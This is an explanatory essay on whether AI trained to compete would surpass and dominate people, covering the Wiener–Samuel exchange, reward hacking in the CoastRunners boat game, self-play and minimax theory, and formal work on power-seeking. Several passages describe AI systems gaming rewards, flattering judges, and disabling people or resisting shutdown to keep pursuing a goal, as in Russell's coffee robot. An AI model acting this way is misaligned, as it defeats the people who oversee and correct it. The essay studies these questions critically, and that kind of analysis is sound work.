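# Whether AI trained to compete with people would surpass and dominate them

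## The claim, its origin and the steps it depends on

The claim is that AI systems trained to compete with people will inevitably outperform them and end up controlling them. To train a system, engineers let it act, score what it does and adjust it to raise later scores. In a competitive system, the score depends on doing better than someone else. The fear that machines might rule people is older than computers. Samuel Butler, an English novelist, predicted in the 1860s that machines would out-evolve people and govern them, as the newsletter Pessimists Archive recounts. About a century later, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made the first serious version of the present claim. He based it on a machine that had learned to win.

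### Wiener's article and Samuel's answer

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it, so that people can always step in and change its course. His main example was checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, adds them up for each legal move and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time and searches the record of past games for the weights that best fit its wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs at IBM showed "a marked superiority" to the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker, though his evidence shows only that the maker could no longer foresee or match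 their play. He also noted that the programs were clumsy in the endgame and that chess programs still played at the level of a fair amateur.

Wiener then moved from checkers to nuclear war. Nobody can train a machine on a record of real nuclear wars, so a machine that decides when to launch would have to learn from a war game, with rules for victory written by people. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices national survival. The machine's speed makes the error hard to correct, and Wiener compared its operators to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees. He advised people to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

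Only one passage concerns domination, and in it Wiener argues by analogy. A slave owner wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Wiener supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, and that as machines operate at a higher level, the rule of machines that Butler foresaw comes nearer. The analogy assumes that a trained machine has something like wishes of its own, as a Greek philosopher did before he was enslaved, but that is the point in dispute. Wiener did not call the outcome inevitable. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that the danger exists "if we don't take a realistic attitude" and attributed it to intellectual laziness.

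Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program had beaten him, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Pessimists Archive). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

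In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported more of Samuel's reasoning. Samuel said the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a man years. He expected programs that rewrite their own rules, and even machines that design more powerful machines, but only after people had understood how to instruct them, which would keep people in control. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently, but guessed that it was about as likely to be built as every American was to have a coronary on the same night. In comments on Wiener's work that he drafted two decades after the exchange, Samuel (1981) still wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

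Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their tone suggests. Suppose a programmer tells a machine to win on points, and the machine derives a plan that ruins the country. The plan follows entirely from what people put into the machine, as Samuel said it must, but it is still the kind of disaster Wiener warned of. Samuel's reply counts against the idea that a will to rule could appear from nowhere, but less against the idea that a harmful plan could follow from a badly chosen goal. His inference that the builder must remain superior to the machine is also doubtful, since his own program beat him even though he understood how it learned.

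### Three steps, and what "inevitably" adds

The claim depends on three steps. First, the system must surpass people, meaning it becomes better than the best of them at the contest. Second, its drive to win must keep guiding its conduct outside the contest. Third, it must come to dominate people, meaning it can decide what happens to them against their will.

Samuel's checkers program shows how easily one can overstate a program's superiority to people. In 1962 it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as "one of the nation's foremost players". *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a University of Alberta history of the program, reports that Nealey had no tournament record to justify that description and lost the game through an elementary blunder. In a six-game rematch, Nealey won one game and drew the other five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders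 for the world championship and lost all eight. So a program trained to win can beat its maker and still be far weaker than the best people, and a competitive objective does not by itself close that gap.

Competitive behavior can fail to carry over beyond training even when a system surpasses everyone. A checkers program can only make legal moves in checkers, so it has no way to affect anything off the board, and its training never rewarded it for doing so. The question is harder for a system with a wider range of actions. One well-known argument holds that intelligence, however great, does not imply a wish to dominate.

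Even a system that tried to win at everything might fail to get control, because it lacked the means or because people stopped it. Wiener doubted that people would stop it because of the machine's speed, but how much speed matters depends on what the machine is connected to. For example, a program that only plays checkers is no threat to anyone, however fast it is.

Machines can also cause harm in ways the three-step claim does not describe. Wiener's war machine is still playing its game when the missiles are launched. It carries nothing over from that game to other settings, and it dominates no one, because there may be no survivors. Burck described a different worry of the 1960s, that people would hand over important decisions, including moral ones, because a computer's answers look neat and clean. People could lose control in that way to a machine with no drive to win. Refuting the three-step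 claim would therefore not show that competitive systems are safe, and an accident of the kind Wiener described would not confirm the claim.

The word "inevitably" makes the claim much harder to prove. The probability of the whole sequence is the chance that AI surpasses people, times the chance that its advantage carries over if it does, times the chance that it gains control if both happen. With an invented figure of 90 percent for each, the result is about 73 percent, which would be alarming but short of inevitable. If the claim covers every competitive system, one clear counterexample disproves it, and checkers programs already beat people at checkers without dominating them.

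That objection does not rule out a weaker reading of the claim, which is that if people build enough such systems, one will eventually surpass and dominate people. If each system had an independent 1 in 100 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 500 would is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. This reading is harder to dismiss, but it needs support for two assumptions, that the chance per system is not practically zero and that people learn nothing from the early failures.

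Part of the claim is that training AI to compete with people would cause it to surpass and dominate them. If a system trained to be useful, and not scored against any rival, were just as likely to do so, the danger would come from its capability, and the training objective would matter little. Testing the claim therefore requires comparing systems trained on different objectives.

### Reward, objectives and the shape of a game

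The idea of a training objective is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. A program, usually called an agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The training objective is the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r₁ is the reward at the first moment and r_T the reward at the last, and training searches for the policy that makes this total as large as possible. The training procedure uses the reward to adjust the policy from outside, so the agent doesn't need to want reward or know that it exists.

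A competitive objective rewards a system for doing better than a rival, which need not be a person. In *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) set two versions of his program against each other. One adjusted its weights after each move, while the other kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If the adjusting version won, its weights passed to the other; if it lost, Samuel's method changed them at random and tried again. This is an early case of self-play, in which a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Good amateurs called the resulting player "tricky but beatable".

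Checkers is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the two players' scores always add up to zero. A sensible player of such a game can assume that the opponent will always pick the reply that lowers the player's score the most. Samuel's program looked some moves ahead on this assumption and chose the move that left it with the best score. Game theorists call this method minimax.

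In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Two drivers who meet at a single-lane bridge can both get across or both end up in the river. Most of trade, politics and war is also general-sum. In Wiener's example, a war game scored on points can be zero-sum because one side's points are the other's losses, but in a nuclear war both sides can lose everything. If a machine were trained on the points alone, nothing in its training would lead it to avoid outcomes in which both sides lose, unless its designers had made the score account for them.

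OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described what became a standard example of the gap between a score and its purpose. An agent was trained on CoastRunners, a video game in which most people take the aim to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

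DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for targets work as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to a goal to make learning easier, and that a shaping reward can change which policy is best. Roughly, a shaping reward is safe when going back loses as much as the progress gained, so that a full circle earns nothing. The boat, however, earned points each time it circled. Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is usually called reward hacking. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) used the same boat to introduce a stricter definition, in which pursuing a substitute reward makes a system do worse at the true objective once its behaviour leaves the range for which the substitute was suited.

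Retellings of the boat example tend to miss that the agent had no competitive objective. The game was a race, but the reward did not depend on beating anyone. The agent collected more points than the human players without taking part in the race they thought they were in. Whether a system has been trained to compete depends on what its reward measures. A reward for crossing the line first would have given the agent no reason to circle, although it might have given it a reason to ram the other boats.

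### Four things "trained to compete with humans" can mean

Sometimes an AI system's opponents are people, as in checkers, and the system gets more reward when its opponent loses. But it can also learn by playing against itself and not face a human until after training.

AI systems can also compete with each other to be chosen by people. For example, two shopping assistants might compete for customers, with each rewarded whenever a customer picks it over the other. The contest is zero-sum between the assistants, but the customer could gain or lose, because an assistant might win by giving better advice or by flattery. Winning depends much more on skill at influencing people than on surpassing them at a game.

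People who talk about machines competing for jobs usually don't mean machines that were trained to compete. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, a history of the period in which Wiener wrote, Hong (2004) reports that American manufacturing used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, and that critics feared mass replacement of workers. Such a machine's objective typically doesn't involve beating a rival. Wiener's own example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. Workers can lose their jobs to a system like that without it having been trained to defeat them, because the competition happens in the labour market, where employers compare costs.

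Finally, selection can act between whole systems, which is closest to what Butler had in mind. Buyers and makers keep and copy the systems that do well and drop the others. Over time, in markets as in biology, this can favour traits that nobody chose and that aren't part of any system's reward.

Evidence from one of these four cases does not always apply to the others. A win at checkers is weak evidence that a flattering assistant will win customers, and layoffs at a factory are no evidence that the machine there has any drive to win. The claim often sounds stronger than it is because its supporters use games to argue that AI would surpass people, the labour market to argue that people would lose out, and evolution to argue that people would lose control.

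### What theory, experiment and observation can show

Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as whether a perfect player of some idealised game would seek certain advantages. A single case in which it would not is enough to refute the claim that such a player must seek them. Whether training produces anything like the idealised player is a separate question. Wiener made this point about the game theory of his day, which fully explained tic-tac-toe but did not describe how actual checkers machines, or admirals, decide what to do.

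Experiments test most directly whether competition is to blame, because they can change the objective and hold everything else fixed. Their value depends heavily on the comparison, and the boat race had none. It shows that an agent can earn a reward without serving the reward's purpose, but not how often that happens or whether a competitive reward would have been worse. Experiments also take place in settings where the agent can do little harm, so they reveal more about carry-over than about control.

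Observing systems in use involves real people and real stakes, but many causes act at once, so it is hard to attribute any result to the training objective. Observation also covers only systems that already exist. When Samuel judged in 1981 that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, he could point to some twenty years of mostly harmless computers. That was good evidence about those computers but much weaker evidence about more capable machines.

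## Theory: what an objective of winning teaches a system

Training a system to win doesn't always make it better than the best people, as Samuel's checkers program showed. Theory explains why it can, and gives a guarantee for one class of games.

### Why outcomes can teach more than people know

A game-playing program can learn to copy people by predicting the move a human chose in each position of recorded games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, warned that human data may put a "ceiling" on such a program, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this. Suppose k experts supplied the data, each equally often in every position, and expert i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A perfect imitator learns the average of these probabilities, (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x). Its expected reward is then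 the average of the experts' expected rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

The proof assumes that the program plays moves in the proportions it learned. If it always plays the most likely move instead, it is in effect taking a majority vote among the experts. Suppose three players each know the right move in 70 percent of positions, their mistakes are independent, and each position has only one tempting wrong move. A program that copies their mixture finds the right move 70 percent of the time, but the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. Voting removes mistakes that only a minority make, but it can't correct those that most of the players share. The researchers tested this with chess models trained on games from the website Lichess. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed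 no similar gain, which the researchers linked to a lack of diversity in its data.

Training on outcomes rewards winning rather than matching human play. The rules of the game determine who won, so training can reinforce a good move that no person has considered or would recognise as good. Silver and colleagues compared a network trained to predict expert moves with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only from games against itself. The network trained on expert moves was stronger at first and remained better at predicting what people would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

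A learner also needs a suitable opponent. Under the Elo system, which chess and Go players use for ratings, a player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Against an equal opponent E is 0.50, and a learner that improves by 50 points raises it to 0.57. Against an opponent 800 points weaker, the same improvement raises E from 0.990 to 0.993, which training can hardly detect. For this reason, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, recommended a sequence of opponents of increasing strength for games that fit the Elo model.

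Self-play produces that sequence without any human effort. In its simplest form it is a loop:

1. Start with some policy, v₁, which may play at random.
2. Freeze a copy of the current policy, vₜ, and use the copy as the opponent.
3. Play many games and adjust the policy until it beats the copy more often than it loses. Call the result vₜ₊₁.
4. Return to step 2 with vₜ₊₁ as the current policy.

AlphaGo Zero used a more elaborate version. In each position, the program used its network to guide a search through possible continuations, and the search usually found better moves than the network alone. After a game ended, training brought the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search and its prediction of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Starting from random moves, the program played 4.9 million games in about three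 days. No people take part in this loop, so nothing in it makes improvement stop at the human level.

### The minimax theorem

How far self-play can go depends on the game. For two-player zero-sum games in which each side has finitely many options, there is a definite end point, which the mathematician John von Neumann identified in 1928. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, p the probabilities with which that player picks each row, and q the probabilities with which the second player picks each column. The first player's expected payoff is pᵀAq, and the minimax theorem is the equation

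max_p min_q pᵀAq = min_q max_p pᵀAq = v.

On the left, the first player commits to a policy, and the second player, who knows it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. When both players choose well, replying second gives no advantage, and both orders give the same number v, the value of the game. Two policies that achieve this value form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

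An equilibrium policy therefore secures at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent, even one who knows the policy in advance. If the game treats both players alike, the value is zero and the policy at least breaks even. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perfect defence". The program needs no model of people to achieve it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggested that this is why programs that never meet a human in training still do well against one. In its example, a program picks the branch of a game where the human's best reply would leave the program with 3 points, but the human replies badly and the program gets 7.

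Matching pennies is about the smallest example. A program and a person each show heads or tails. The program wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ:

| | Person shows heads | Person shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Program shows tails | −1 | +1 |

If the program shows heads with probability p, it averages 2p − 1 against a person who always shows heads and 1 − 2p against one who always shows tails. The lower of these two averages is highest at p = ½, where both are zero, so no opponent can beat a program that has settled on ½ on average.

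But the equilibrium program doesn't beat anyone either. It averages zero even against a person who shows heads every time, while a child who noticed the pattern would win every round. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect program always draws with an attentive adult. So the theorem guarantees that an equilibrium player won't do worse than people, averaged over both sides of the game. It does better only if people make mistakes that worsen their results against it. Such mistakes are common in chess and Go, even at the highest level, so there is a lot of room to play better than the best people.

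### Exploitability, and self-play that hasn't converged

A policy's exploitability is the amount it loses on average, relative to the value of the game, v, against an opponent who plays the best response to it. For the first player it is v − min_q pᵀAq. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. In matching pennies, a program that shows heads 60 percent of the time has an exploitability of 0.2, because it loses an average of 0.2 points per round to a person who always shows tails. A program that always shows heads has an exploitability of 1.

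The minimax guarantee applies only to equilibrium policies, which self-play doesn't always produce. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) notes that self-play finds a Nash equilibrium only if it converges. It may not converge in matching pennies if one program plays both sides and each side in turn switches to the best reply to the other. When the matching side shows heads, the other side switches to tails. The matching side then switches to tails, the other side goes back to heads, and the cycle repeats forever. Each switch beats the opponent's latest choice, but after a thousand switches the program is as exploitable as it was at the start.

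*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that basic self-play works well in transitive games, where if A beats B and B beats C then A beats C, but can cycle in games like rock-paper-scissors. Adjusting the strategy gradually is not enough to prevent this. In *GARIP*'s (2026) experiments on small games, plain self-play with gradual adjustments spiralled away from the equilibrium and never converged.

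Averaging each side's play over time helps. In matching pennies, each side shows heads half the time over the whole cycle, which is the equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) recounts the general result. If both players of a two-player zero-sum game use learning rules whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks to zero, then the average of their policies over time approaches a Nash equilibrium. For one such method, which many poker programs use, the error bound after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A related approach, fictitious self-play, trains the program against a random sample of all its past versions instead of the latest one.

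An average over all of training is awkward to use when each policy is a large network, and engineers would most like to release the final network. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives stronger guarantees that the policy actually in play approaches the equilibrium and stays near it. These guarantees cover games small enough to write out as a table.

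For games as large as Go, nobody can even measure how far a program is from equilibrium, because an exact calculation would have to go through the entire tree of possible games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead trained a second program to look for weaknesses in the first, and it learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for chess, shogi and Go. (People have also beaten very strong Go programs with unusual play.)

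I wouldn't conclude from this that self-play usually fails.

 

AlphaGo Zero's training progressed smoothly, without the oscillations that Silver and colleagues expected from earlier literature. A program can also have a serious weakness in its play and still beat every person who doesn't know what it is. Exploitability therefore matters less for whether a system surpasses people in ordinary play than for whether it could hold out against people determined to stop it, since they would look for the weakness.

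### Shared interests, and more than two players

Now change the payoffs so that the two players want the same thing. A program and a person walk towards each other in a corridor, and each picks a side. They score a point each if they choose the same side (both left or both right, from a common point of view) and nothing otherwise:

| | Person goes left | Person goes right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program goes left | 1 | 0 |
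| Program goes right | 0 | 1 |

Two copies of the program will soon settle on one side, say left, and score 1 every time. That is a Nash equilibrium and the best possible result, so training has nothing left to improve. But if the program then plays with a person who always goes right, it scores 0 every time. Choosing by coin flip would have scored ½ on average. "Both right" was an equally good equilibrium, and the program couldn't have learned from self-play which one people use. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because a player can use its strategy from one equilibrium against an opponent's strategy from another and lose nothing.

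Hu and colleagues ran a larger version with ten levers. Two players score only if they pull the same lever, and they get 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play scored 1 point with their own training partners but failed completely with agents from separate training runs. When the researchers randomly relabelled the levers for each player during training, the agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, and could then coordinate with agents they hadn't trained with. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a cooperative version of their earlier illustration, in which a program plans on a joint score of 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1. They also observed the effect with real people in a cooking game.

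A system that has to work with people, bargain with them or win them over therefore needs to learn something about people. Developers can supply that knowledge through human data or human partners, so this isn't a permanent barrier. But such a system can't take the easy route to superhuman skill, in which a machine needs only the rules and a copy of itself to play against. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that zero-sum games are rare.

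A third player is enough to break the guarantee, even when the game is still zero-sum. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If everyone flips a fair coin, everyone averages zero and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if two of the players secretly agree to show the same side, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 point per round. A program that plays its equilibrium policy perfectly would lose steadily to two cooperating people, as would a person to two cooperating programs. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) confirms that the strong guarantees disappear in games with many players and general-sum payoffs, but it also describes poker strategies that were trained with the same method on non-zero-sum versions of the game and could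 defeat top professionals.

The two-player theorem does cover one contest in which people are only judges. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that train a language model by having its answers compete with another policy's for human preference. One side's gain in preference is the other's loss, so an equilibrium exists, and in the basic version the equilibrium policy's answers win at least half the time against any rival's. The survey describes such a policy as aligned. This is a narrow sense of the word, because the guarantee concerns only what judges prefer, or what a model predicts they would prefer, so if judges prefer flattery, the equilibrium policy flatters them.

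### Whether a slight advantage wins nearly everything

A common argument for the wider claim is that AI wouldn't need to be much better than people, because small advantages add up. The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* illustrates this with a video game whose ratings run from 0 to about 14,000. An average player has a rating of around 2,000, and every 1,500-point advantage triples the odds of winning. A top player is eight such steps above an average one, which gives odds of 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

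The arithmetic is right, but it applies to an enormous gap in skill. A player who is 100 points ahead on that scale, which is closer to "slightly" better, wins about 52 percent of games. Similarly, the Elo formula gives an expected score of 0.91 for a 400-point lead but only 0.55 for a 35-point lead. Multiplying odds up the scale also assumes that strength is a single quantity, which is false in games with cycles.

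Repetition could rescue the argument, but only if the prize goes to the winner of a whole series of games, or if gains from one game help to win the next. A player who wins 55 percent of independent games has about an 84 percent chance of winning a series of 101 games, and a 99.9 percent chance of winning a series of 1,001. But if each game carries its own prize, the weaker player still gets 45 percent of the prizes.

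The outcome also depends on resources. Suppose the loser of each game hands over one chip, and play continues until one side has none. With 10 chips each, the player who wins 55 percent of games ends up with everything 88 percent of the time. If that player starts with 1 chip against 19, the chance is only 19 percent, because an early loss ends the contest. With 10 chips against 90, it is 87 percent. The better player therefore does not need equal resources, provided that it can survive a run of bad luck and that chips don't affect who wins each game. In war or business, resources usually do affect who wins. If the richer side's extra resources cut the better player's chance of winning each game from 55 percent to 45, that player's chance of winning the 10-against-10 contest falls to 12 percent.

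The calculations also assume fixed rules. Chess players can't change the rules during a game, but people losing to a machine might change the rules, cut off its access or refuse to play. A machine with enough influence might change the rules too. And where a single defeat is permanent, skill may matter less than which side can recover from losing. A machine that needs to win only once can lose most of its contests and still be likely to succeed eventually.

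The essay's second argument defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition, so anything more intelligent than people controls them by definition. But success at Go or any other game is then no longer evidence that a program is more intelligent in this sense, and whether AI would be more intelligent than people becomes the same question as whether it would control them.

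For a closed contest between two sides with opposed interests, the mathematics gives good support to the first step of the claim. With enough training, and enough human mistakes to punish, a system can surpass people without ever having studied them. A contest is closed when the payoff table lists every available action in advance. A Go program's table, for example, contains only legal moves. If a system could also acquire more computing power or interfere with its opponent, it would be playing a larger game with a different table, and a policy that is optimal on the board might not be optimal there. The minimax theorem does not specify the best policy for that larger game.

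## Theory: whether a system trained to win would seek power over people

In a larger game, where a system can also gather resources or interfere with its opponent, doing either might improve its chance of winning. In 2019, several well-known AI researchers publicly debated whether a capable system would try to do these things.

### LeCun and Zador against Russell

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador started the argument with their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They thought that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because both helped our ancestors reproduce. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems did not evolve that way, so in their view these systems don't need one, and their intelligence can serve whatever goal people set. They also noted that dominance does not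 track intelligence even among clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males frequently fight over mates.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in a Facebook thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch it off, pressing the button raises the chance of delivering the coffee from 99 percent to 100 percent, and the reward includes no penalty for pressing it. The optimal policy is therefore to press the button, even if the robot has no survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

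Zador replied that people would retaliate. Suppose that if the robot disables a person, other people, or robots built to protect them, stop it with probability r. The robot then gains by pressing the button only if r is below 1 percent. In Russell's example, r is zero. LeCun's main reply was that designers would put safeguards into the objective. In the example, a penalty for harming people would be enough if it exceeded a hundredth of the value of a cup of coffee. He added that designers could correct an objective when it caused trouble, and that a specialised machine built to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power.

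Russell's example shows that a machine could be dangerous without a built-in urge to dominate, but not how often designers would leave out the penalty. Russell thought they did so all the time, and he mentioned social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years before, which Russell took as proof that the company had started with the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, concluded that the dispute came down to whether people can make a machine's values match their own, and how sure they need to be. He suggested that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, but Russell was not.

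The coffee robot has no rival, so if Russell is right, a system can have a reason to disable people without being trained to compete. A competitive objective would add another. If the robot were rewarded for beating the person to the coffee, disabling the person would help it win even if the person couldn't switch it off. Competitive training also weakens LeCun and Zador's contrast with evolution. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that some proposed AI training methods resemble evolution in various respects.

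### The instrumental argument in steps

Russell's example is a special case of an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. It goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent has some final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and it chooses the actions that it expects to advance that goal most.
2. Some things help with almost any final goal. They include staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, and gaining resources, information and skill.
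3. An agent with almost any final goal therefore has a reason to pursue these things as instrumental goals.
4. So even people who don't know an agent's final goal can predict that it will probably pursue them.

Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most or all of these instrumental goals are forms of power. He adds that the argument predicts a catastrophe only if we also assume that intelligence doesn't guarantee good final goals, that developers can't be sure before release that they have trained out the tendency to seek power, and that a very capable agent's pursuit of power would turn out badly for people.

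The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that having a reason to do something doesn't mean an agent will do it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument also requires agents to seek not just some power, but so much that success would permanently disempower humanity, a claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob someone for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

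Thorstad stays out of the bank because he has other goals. A system whose only goal was to win would have no such restraint, so his objection is weakest for the system that the claim describes. But anyone making this reply would have to show that training on a competitive reward produces a system with only one goal.

### A formal measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the instrumental argument into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward R(s) in each state s. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the value of later rewards, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects when it starts from s. The researchers then consider a whole distribution D of reward functions, which stand for the goals an agent might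 have, and define

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

POWER is how well the agent could do from s, averaged over its possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose a robot has two possible actions. One shuts it down, which puts it in a final state that it can never leave. The other takes it into a hallway with three doors, each leading to a different final state. Each final state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number, while the hallway has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

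Suppose the robot cares only about where it ends up, and each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are reached through the hallway, so entering it is optimal in three cases out of four. With 99 doors off the hallway instead of three, entering it would be optimal in 99 cases out of 100.

The result holds even if rewards aren't random. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The 10 lies behind the hallway in 18 of these and in the shutdown state in six. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean a majority of the ways to assign the same rewards to the states. They apply this to Pac-Man, where touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore make avoiding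 the ghosts optimal, though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

More POWER doesn't always make an action optimal more often. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the action with more POWER is optimal only a third of the time. A train journey can give the same figures. Suppose a traveller wants to reach the best of three towns and, other things equal, to arrive early. The central station connects to all three, but a local station is a faster way to two of them. He should go through the central station only if the third town is the best.

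Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies in fully observable models with a finite number of states. They only conjectured that such policies would also gather resources at the expense of other agents, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

The theorems also average over goals, but a system trained to win would have learned a more specific one. Whether it would have a reason to resist a shutdown depends largely on what counts as winning. A chess program that aims to win one game has no reason to resist once the game is over. LeCun made the same point about the coffee robot, which has no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee. A program that aims to win as many games as possible always has another game to play, so a shutdown would always keep it from winning more.

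### Power when several agents want it

An opponent's choices also affect what an agent can achieve. Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended POWER to games, and the two published the result under screen names: midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. A player's POWER is now the best reward that the player could expect, averaged over the player's possible goals, if everyone else's policies stayed fixed. In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. For such games the theorem is

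POWER₁ + … + POWERₙ ≥ c,

and the two sides are equal exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, where c is zero, suppose the program always shows heads and the person always shows tails. The person wins every round and has a POWER of 1. The program could also win every round by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1 and the total is 2. If both flip fair coins, neither can raise their expected payoff above zero, so the total is zero. As players improve, they stop making exploitable mistakes, and at equilibrium the total reaches its minimum. One player can then have more POWER only if another has less, which Stavrianos calls power-scarcity.

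One commenter on the post found the conclusion obvious, and another disliked that the measure gives players more total power when they all play badly. A bigger limitation for the present claim is that the theorem doesn't predict who gets the larger share of POWER. Two perfect players of matching pennies have equal POWER. The theorem also covers only constant-sum games. The follow-up post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* treats common-payoff games as the opposite extreme and only hypothesises about the games in between.

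Agents whose goals are unrelated fall between these extremes. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, simulated such agents with help from Simon Suo. Two agents, representing a human and an AI, move around a grid of nine cells, and each of the 81 combinations of their positions gives each agent a reward. The human agent first learns its best policy alone, then keeps that policy fixed while the AI agent learns the best response to it. Harris chose this setup because he assumed that a powerful AI would learn far faster than people.

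If the two agents have identical rewards, they always have the same POWER, and the human agent gains when the AI agent is in the centre, where it has the most moves available. If their rewards are independent, the human agent does best when it is in the centre and the AI agent is in a corner. Harris concluded that, at least in the settings he examined, agents without competing final goals still tend, on average, to compete over useful positions.

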